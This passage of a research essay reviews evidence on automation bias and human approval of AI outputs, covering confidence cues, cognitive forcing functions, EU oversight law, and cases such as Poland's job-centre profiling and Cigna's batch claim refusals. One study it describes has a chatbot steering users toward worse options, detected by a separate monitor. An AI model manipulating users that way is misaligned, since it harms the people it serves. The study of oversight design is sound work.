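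The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light with an accuracy score for each case. The score was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know the group assignments scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the group that saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

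This is promising. In the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer version of ChatGPT. The confidence interval also includes effects too small to matter much.

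The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues because the same physicians received both. The traffic light probably did more, since general information about an AI's accuracy has had weak effects elsewhere, but only a trial with separate groups could confirm this. The average score also combines flawed and sound recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from green lights making physicians more willing to accept good advice rather than red lights helping them reject errors.

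A higher score also doesn't prove that the physicians thought more critically. Someone who rejects ChatGPT's diagnosis because the light is red may just be deferring to three other AIs. This could still be good for patients, but the result would then depend on how accurate the traffic light is.

The description of the trial doesn't mention physicians having to acknowledge the cues, so the gain apparently came from telling them which recommendations to doubt, without requiring a response. Nobody has shown that adding a confirmation button would improve this design.

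### What if the cue is wrong?

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when a cue about an AI's reliability is misleading. In the experiment, 184 people were given 20 difficult logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, they saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

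The label was well calibrated on eight puzzles, meaning it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was poorly calibrated on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five. The percentages below are converted from the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report.

| | Well-calibrated label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
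| People who were right and gave in to wrong advice | 12% | 32% |
| People who were wrong and rejected correct advice | 35% | 86% |

A label that overstated confidence made people almost three times as likely to abandon a correct answer. Understating confidence did more harm, because people rejected nearly all the correct advice that could have helped them.

Participants rated the advice as slightly less useful when its label was misleading, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed this. But the main results fit a simpler explanation, that people followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, whether or not the confidence was justified. They used the label to decide when to rely on the AI, and became no better at judging this for themselves.

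The experiment has important limitations. Every participant saw confidence labels, so it can't show whether good labels are better than none, or whether misleading ones are worse. Participants also all had the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same label, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles rather than the labels. The AI was wrong half the time and showed misleading confidence on a third of its answers, which makes it much worse than most systems people would use at work.

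*Engaging with AI* (2025) partly fills the first gap. After its researchers added confidence levels to an AI's advice, people relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Adding detailed explanations had little immediate effect on reliance. A short, accurate signal about which answers to doubt may therefore be more useful than a detailed explanation of each answer.

### When the AIs agree on a mistake

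A traffic light based on other AI models will work badly if those models make the same mistakes as the AI they check. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and the light turns red for 24 of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. A person who checks only the red cases examines about 73 recommendations instead of 1,000, and a third of those are wrong. This is a much better use of attention than a prompt for every recommendation. But if the models share more of the AI's mistakes and the light turns red for only 10 of the 30, the other 20 wrong recommendations will get a green light.

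The traffic light probably worked better in the trial by Qazi and colleagues than it would in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models could presumably detect many of them. ChatGPT's own errors are more likely to occur in cases that other models also get wrong. A test with those errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

Agreement between AIs can be very persuasive even when they are wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from several AIs. When a team started with the right answer, the AIs misled it in 1.7% of cases, but this rose to more than 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. When a single AI confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the team then failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

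Evidence of a different kind, such as a laboratory result or a failed software test, is less likely to share an AI's mistakes than another AI's opinion is. In the simulated engine fire, the engine readings could have provided such evidence. An alert that the checklist and the readings pointed to different engines would have given the crew a specific reason to stop, unlike a button to confirm that they had read the checklist.

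If no such evidence is available, an AI can argue against the person's decision even when its own prediction is the same. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested this kind of AI devil's advocate. The AI reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether its predictions were generally good or bad. People who face an objection to every decision apparently become more suspicious of both good and bad advice, because they can't tell from the objection which decisions are wrong.

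## Does it help to ask for more than a click?

Requiring people to think about a case before they accept a machine's advice has reduced overreliance in some experiments but not in others. In the best-known experiment, it helped people catch wrong advice but did not improve their decisions overall.

Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to go through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. Unlike an acknowledgement, a forcing function either requires something hard to provide without looking at the case, such as the person's own answer, or imposes a delay so that skipping the check no longer saves time.

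Many of these designs hold back the machine's recommendation at first. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that this makes people consider the options themselves, but that the information they receive still explains only the machine's choice, so it gives them little help in judging the alternatives.

### Advice on request, answering first, or waiting

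*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions in an online experiment with 199 participants. Each participant saw photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave good advice on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so participants could catch the error by looking at the photo.

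In the two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, in one of them with a confidence level if the AI was unsure. The forcing designs gave the same explanation but changed when people saw it:

- Advice on request: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Answering first: participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
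- Waiting: a message stated for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | no advice to follow | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

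On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost. But people still followed the wrong advice about half the time, and they did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simple wait is as good as answering first.

### What forcing costs when the AI is right

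Across all meals, people with the forcing designs did no better than people who saw the advice at once, probably because they also rejected more good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the results this way, and the averages in the table fit. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw its advice at once picked the right ingredient, compared with about 67% of those with a forcing design.

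People became a little better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of the AI in general, though they were still poor at it. The share who didn't follow the AI rose by 16 points when it was wrong and by about five when it was right, which raised d′ from roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

The forcing designs added 19 correct choices per 100 meals when the AI was wrong and lost about five per 100 when it was right. At those rates, they improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five, and few organisations would use an AI that is wrong that often. This threshold is rough, because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. Professionals who can do the task well without help would also lose less by rejecting good advice.

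Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The table shows how much this could matter in the earlier example, where a traffic light turns red for 73 of 1,000 recommendations, including 24 of the 30 wrong ones. It applies the rates from the meal experiment and a 30-second wait.

| | Forcing on all 1,000 cases | Forcing on the 73 flagged cases |
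|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions gained when the AI is wrong | about 6 | about 5 |
| Correct decisions lost when the AI is right | about 49 | about 2 |
| Time spent waiting | 8.3 hours | 36 minutes |

The flagged cases account for most of the benefit and very little of the cost, provided that the flags are this good.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Having people give their own answer before they see the AI's suits advice better than approval. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a programmer would gain little from a coding agent if they had to write each command before the agent proposed it. When people are approving an action, it makes more sense to have them question the proposed action.

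Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had put an error into three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and the draft repeated it. After a first look, participants did one of four things:

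- They clicked a "Proceed" button.
- They chose at least one step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words.
- They named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- They did both exercises, starting with the assumptions.

Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the error.

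People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who considered what-ifs, who accepted it most often. But none of the three exercise groups, including the one that did both exercises, differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise works best, which may be true, but these results don't show that it works better than a click.

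A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the "Proceed" group, and reverses the raw order of all four groups. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent. One possible explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. That would also explain why it makes the tasks with errors look easier than the others, when in the raw data they were harder. If so, examining assumptions cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, a strong result. But Ghosh and colleagues don't mention such a mix-up, so neither reading is reliable until they clear it up.

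The groups started at about the same size, but 60 people finished the study in the "Proceed" group and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. If the least patient people left, those who remained would look more careful even if the exercise had no effect. On the other hand, everyone, including the "Proceed" group, had to rate the plan and write feedback, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The experiment may therefore understate how much the exercises would add to a bare approval button.

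In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. The assumptions exercise led them back to a step of the plan, where they noticed that it seemed to rely on information the task didn't provide. The exercise plausibly works by turning a vague request to check into a specific question. But it only covers steps that are in the plan, so it doesn't directly help people notice a missing one. GPT-4o also wrote the listed assumptions, and a model that has misunderstood a task may well leave out the assumption that matters.

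Users rated the combination of both exercises as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but it had no clear advantage in catching errors.

### When the lighter design did better

If mental effort makes people catch errors, an explanation they have to finish themselves should work better than a complete one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none.

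Partial explanations, which leave gaps for people to fill, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A designer who already has a good explanation would therefore have no reason to remove parts of it, at least on tasks like these.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) also found an advantage for the less demanding design. 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and a work presentation. At certain points, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of these recommendations. When a separate monitoring system showed a warning at the right moment, they followed 53.7%. When the same warning also required a written reply, it had no detectable benefit over no warning.

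Writing the reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, or people may have used the reply to justify what they already wanted to do. The researchers tested neither idea, and with only 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The written reply didn't visibly help, but the results don't show that it made the warning less effective. The figures also cover only recommendations that people had reason to resist, so they can't show whether the warning made people reject good ones too.

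In the same experiment, people who were taught about manipulation beforehand pointed out more of the chatbot's attempts, but didn't follow significantly fewer of its recommendations. Adding an exercise that required them to write something made no difference. Recognising a problem and acting on it seem to be partly separate, as they were for people who could name a false software publisher but had installed the program anyway.

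Other results are less favourable still. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies in which forcing functions failed to protect people from a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

### Can a forcing step become routine too?

People can learn to satisfy a forcing step without thinking, and some do so within an hour. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately inconvenient chatbots. One chatbot accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. One participant padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into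 new prompts. Some doctors similarly type a meaningless reason to get past a prescribing alert.

Of the other five designs, one asked for the user's own draft answer before replying, which resembles answering first in the meal experiment. Another blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and a third showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time. The fourth gave only one sentence per turn, and the fifth responded only with questions.

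| | Ordinary chatbot | The six designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 3.2 minutes | up to 6.6 minutes | less than with any of the six |
| Workload | lowest of the chatbots | significantly higher in all six | lower than with many of the six |
| Sense of owning the text, out of 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 to 4.3 | 4.7 |

All six designs took longer on average than writing without AI, so for these short texts the extra steps removed the main practical reason to use a chatbot. Chen and Gero didn't plant any wrong advice, so their study can't show whether the extra effort helped people catch errors. They tested how much people remembered of their own texts, a rough sign of how closely people had engaged with what they wrote. On a scale from 0 to 1, average recall was 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.40 higher with the one that only asked questions.

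The chatbot that asked for a draft answer first was the only one of the six that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the chatbot's prose without working through it. If so, answering first gets people to think before they see the AI's output but does little to make them examine it. This matters when the AI produces something long, such as a report or a program, because a person can start with the right idea and still miss an error further in.

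None of the experiments in this section followed people for weeks or tested professionals on their own cases. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues and by Chen and Gero took about an hour. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they had picked ingredients that weren't on the plate for more than half of the questions. This is sensible in online research, but an employer can't exclude the people who click carelessly, and they are the ones who most need a forcing function.

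Evidence from similar designs is mixed. For a year and a half, radiologists in the German breast screening study read the images before seeing any AI marks. No group saw the marks first, so the study doesn't show how much the order mattered. Making users swipe across the key line of a software dialog became less effective within 20 repetitions. A 30-second wait could also become less effective as people learn to spend it reading their email.

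### Will people put up with the extra work?

The best-known objection to forcing functions is that people dislike the effective ones. Buçinca and colleagues found some support for this, but less than later papers tend to suggest. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences weren't significant.

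The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation in which people handled the AI's wrong advice better when they liked and trusted the system less. The extra effort could explain this, but so could noticing the AI's errors, which gives people good reason to trust it less and not to want to use it often. If noticing errors explains much of the correlation, making the step more pleasant wouldn't remove the dislike.

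The people who benefit most from forcing designs may also like them least. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the first increase was significant. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers rated the two about the same.

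However, the gap between the two groups depends on the measure. The share of people who found the right ingredient to replace rose almost as much among low scorers (from 9% to 26%) as among high scorers (from 8% to 29%). So people who don't enjoy hard thinking also noticed more of the AI's errors. They were less successful at the harder second step, choosing a good replacement, perhaps because they lacked knowledge rather than motivation.

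At work, users can often refuse a step they dislike. Some Claude Code users already switch off permission checks that take a few seconds each, and a 30-second wait would add 100 minutes a day for someone who answers 200 prompts. Chen and Gero consider letting users turn such steps on and off, and cite ChatGPT's Study Mode, which works through a problem instead of just answering it, as a sign that some people want them. Their participants had good reasons to want a choice. For example, one already knew what to argue and needed supporting facts, so a chatbot that kept asking questions just got in the way. But an optional step will mostly reach people who already intend to be careful.

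### Making the check cheaper

A designer can make advice quicker to check instead of slowing down careless acceptance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept wrong advice are able to think critically, but they weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit and often decide that checking isn't worth it.

A simple version of this calculation uses four quantities: the chance p that the advice is wrong, the chance c that a check would reveal the error, the loss L if the error gets through, and the cost k of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

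p × c × L > k

If 3% of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 80% of the errors, a one-minute check saves time only if a missed error wastes more than about 42 minutes. If the check takes ten seconds, the threshold falls to about seven minutes. A more accurate AI raises the threshold, because each check is less likely to find an error.

The formula also shows why an employee and an organisation may disagree. The employee spends time and effort on the check, but a patient or a customer may bear most of the loss. Skipping checks may therefore be sensible for the employee, and a prompt that requires a click doesn't change that. Accountability can, because it puts some of the loss on the person who should have checked.

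Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer didn't reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but it did on harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it, which fits the experiment in which people who could lose a bonus clicked through fewer bad software dialogs. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow or that came with a hard maze.

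This helps explain why so many earlier experiments found that explanations don't help. In one, people answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. In another, they estimated the calories in a meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients was no easier than making the estimate. People who saw an explanation may even have taken it as a sign that the AI was competent, without reading it closely.

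The same reasoning applies to the forcing designs. With a compulsory 30-second wait, thinking takes almost no extra time because the person has to wait anyway, though checking is no easier. A required written reply adds work without making it easier to tell whether the advice is wrong. The full explanations in the spelling and network experiments probably did make wrong advice easier to spot, which would explain why they worked better than the partial ones.

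An approval gate could make checking easier by listing the files that a command will delete, or by showing a document before and after the change. A maze route is unusually easy to check, though, because anyone can follow it and see whether it leads out. A doctor can't confirm a diagnosis by reading a better explanation of it if the diagnosis depends on a test that nobody has ordered. A fluent explanation may then reduce the effort of agreeing more than the effort of checking, so asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first is probably safer.

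## What happens when confirming the AI's output is an official duty?

An official duty to confirm a machine's output doesn't ensure that staff check it. European data protection law requires more than a recorded click, but outsiders can rarely prove that someone approved an output without properly checking it. In the best-known cases, staff also had practical reasons to agree with the machine, whatever they thought of its advice.

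### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as the refusal of a loan typically does. There are exceptions, for instance if the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation can stay outside the article by having an employee make the final decision, so the protection depends heavily on what the employee has to do.

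The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through system design. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and migration. The provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and disregard or reverse its output. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

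These AI Act duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers all the main duties for high-risk systems, so it includes both articles.

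| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Serious decisions about people based solely on automated processing | High-risk AI systems |
| Software that only applies rules written by people | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Who has the duty | The organisation that makes the decision | The provider and the deployer |
| Role of the human | Meaningful involvement takes the decision outside the article | Must be able to oversee the system and reject its output |
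| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The second row matters because the three most prominent cases of alleged rubber-stamping all involved fairly simple rules. Article 14 might not cover such systems even after 2027. Yet the clerk does much the same job with either kind of software, reading a recommendation on the screen and deciding whether to disagree.

The AI Act contains one explicit confirmation step. If a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer generally can't act on the match until two people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because students who worked in pairs in Skitka's flight simulator made as many errors as students who worked alone.

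### Is a recorded click enough?

A click alone is unlikely to count as a human decision under the GDPR. According to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, organisations can't avoid Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

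Courts have also found that a decision can be automated despite a human's formal role in it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a complaint by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered the employees' part in the decisions little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by the German agency SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides about the loan.

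Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that an organisation could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They also think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. A confirmation given without real review may therefore go unchallenged for years.

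A written reason gives outsiders more to examine. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) suggests recording what would have changed the decision. A benefits clerk might write, "Refused because her savings are above the limit. I would approve if the second account belongs to her daughter." A colleague can check who owns the account, whereas "I have reviewed this case" gives them nothing to check.

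Courts already require judges to explain some of their decisions. Lumbroso describes a 1980 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded. But people can invent a plausible explanation after making up their minds, and a language model can now write one in seconds. A written explanation therefore helps only if someone occasionally checks it against the case file.

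### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The software added up points for eight facts from a person's registration and 16 answers that a clerk entered during an interview, then recommended a group. It used fixed rules, without machine learning. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third could get very little.

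Clerks could change the system's result but rarely did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they changed just under 1% of results, and researchers who later studied the system put the share below 4%.

It is hard to believe that the software was nearly always right, which would make such figures unremarkable under the approval-rate formula. The law required the help to suit each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the software to put 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others, without any statistical analysis to match the groups to people's needs. The software didn't produce even that split. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. If just 10% of the recommendations were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of all recommendations corrected at most 10% of the errors, and clerks who changed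 4% corrected at most 40%.

The clerks seem to have agreed with the software for reasons other than trust in it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch explains that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They also had to justify their choice only if it differed from the software's.

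Much of this may not have been automation bias in the strict sense. A clerk could see that a recommendation was wrong and follow it anyway because disagreeing was slow and risky. Warning such a clerk about automation bias would do little good.

The low figures may also understate the clerks' influence. Some entered answers they knew would lead to the group they wanted, and these cases would appear in the statistics as agreement with the computer. In many offices the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

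Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a government regulation specified which personal data the system used, when a statute passed by parliament should have done so. The government then abolished the profiling because of this ruling, not because of the quality of the human check.

### The Home Office's unequal buttons

The British evidence concerns the design of the interface. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's training materials after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, and they had longer to change a rejection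 than an acceptance.

If explaining a rejection took three minutes and accepting took five seconds, an official who doubted 20 recommendations could save almost an hour by accepting them all. Privacy International also refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", which would make saving that time more tempting, though it gives no figures for them.

The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) reported campaigners' fears that officials would rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations. It described IPIC as artificial intelligence, but the Home Office says the tool uses "business rules" and is not trained.

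ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on what the Home Office had to disclose, includes the department's account of the tool. The department says it has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system. Privacy International read the training materials as showing that IPIC's recommendations cover bail conditions and deportations, whereas the Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next. The regulator accepted the department's account, but it was ruling on disclosure and did not test how carefully officials review recommendations.

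These accounts are compatible, because a department can have no target for acceptances and still set targets for finished cases, which would favour the quicker button. Neither side reports how often officials accept recommendations, how often they catch errors or how long they spend on each case. In a later complaint by Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. We would expect this if the form didn't ask for reasons, so their absence doesn't show whether the officials had looked at the file.

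Asking about rejections is reasonable because the answers show where the rules go wrong. But it also means that a person who agrees with the machine can finish sooner, as was the case in Poland and in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

Dropping the requirement for everyone would make it harder to check why officials made their decisions. In Virginia, a risk tool identified some people convicted of nonviolent felonies as suitable for an alternative to prison. Lumbroso explains that judges could follow or ignore this recommendation without giving a reason. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The study doesn't show that the tool widened this gap, or that requiring reasons would have narrowed it. But nobody could examine the judges' reasons in individual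 cases.

A compromise would be to ask officials to explain every rejection and a random sample of acceptances. This would keep the information about bad rules, and officials could no longer be sure that agreeing with the AI would let them avoid questions.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Very short review times are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than frequent agreement with the software. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests and treatments that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

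The doctors could have reviewed very few of the claims carefully, even if they spent almost no time on the rest. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on just 1% of them would have taken 250 hours.

A quick review can still be useful if the reviewer has evidence to look at, as the outside radiologist did when sorting mismatches between an AI and X-ray reports in only seconds each. But a doctor who approves a batch without opening the files can't notice that one patient needed an unusual test.

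Cigna replied that the software was a simple way of matching codes and not AI, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. A patient could still end up with the bill. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the codes really do settle whether Cigna should pay, a doctor may have nothing useful to add, and the signature would serve mainly to meet that requirement.

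### Can awareness be a legal duty?

The AI Act addresses automation bias through awareness, one of the weaker remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read Article 14 as requiring them only to notify people that the bias exists. A notice about responsibility had no measurable effect on what people did in the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, it should oblige providers to take measures that work.

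The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which has the least control over the problem. A provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but it can't decide how many cases a clerk gets each day or how a supervisor reacts to a rejection. In Poland, caseloads and supervisors' reactions seem to have mattered most. The AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read a similar obligation into the deployer's duty to provide training and support, but until a court does, deployers can dispute it.

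Another objection is that the article names only overreliance, so providers could comply by designing systems that encourage people to reject more advice, including good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines don't gain power over decisions. But if a system correctly recommends paying a benefit and a suspicious official refuses, the applicant loses the money just as if the machine had made the mistake.

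Enforcement would be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions that reviewers received and the time stamps of their decisions. Time stamps would be strong evidence in a case like Cigna's, but much weaker evidence if reviewers kept each file open for ten minutes whether or not they read it.

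People often disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider set as its minimum for fairness. A reviewer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold. If the reviewer approves the selection, a court can't easily tell whether the approval was automation bias or a reasonable judgement.

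This difficulty is smaller with factual errors. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office had listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An agency could plant dummy files with such mistakes and count how many its officials catch. This would measure only part of their job, but it would show whether they open the files.

A confirmation step could also help a provider avoid these duties. The AI Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they pose no significant risk, which the provider judges for itself. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on such a system anyway, and that the act sets no standard for the review. However, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile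 individuals.

They propose that the technical standards for the act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement might be the best method, but they expect few would be willing to pay for it. The postponement, which was partly meant to have standards ready before the duties begin, at least gives the standards bodies more time.

### Legitimacy and blame

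In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that they can make things worse, because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

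The Home Office case fits part of this argument. The department defended IPIC by pointing out that it only makes recommendations and that staff can reject them. The regulator repeated this in its ruling, which contains no figures on how often staff do so. This shows that the mere existence of a reject button can reassure an official body, though it doesn't show that IPIC is faulty.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, whereas the human operator takes the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The train driver who went to prison after the Purley crash may be an example. An approval log makes it even easier to blame an individual, because it records who made each decision and when.

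The more immediate fear for Polish clerks was getting into trouble for disagreeing with the computer. They had to justify any change, and a change stood out among thousands of acceptances. For someone in that position, agreeing is usually safer, even if it would look terrible in a later inquiry.

### What a human signature can still do

A reviewer's signature doesn't by itself give people a right to appeal, though defenders of human review point out that a named reviewer gives them someone to appeal to. In Poland, a clerk approved every classification, yet AlgorithmWatch reports that the profiling law gave unemployed people no way to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention. Cigna's patients could appeal, but ProPublica found an internal estimate that only about 5% of them would.

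A stronger argument for requiring confirmation is that it leaves a record. Journalists could calculate that doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim only because the doctors had to sign the refusals and the company tracked the time. If the software had refused the claims by itself, there would have been no human review to expose as inadequate. Likewise, researchers could question the Polish clerks' role because someone had counted the changes they made.

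Human reviewers can also stop obvious errors, even if they miss most of the subtle ones. The testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved most of the dangerous commands but still stopped some. An official who opens a file may notice at once that the photograph shows the wrong person. This benefit disappears if the workload or the design leads officials to decide without opening the file.

Green could accept all of this and still object that if an agency could not have introduced the software without promising human review, a weak check is partly responsible for every error the software makes.
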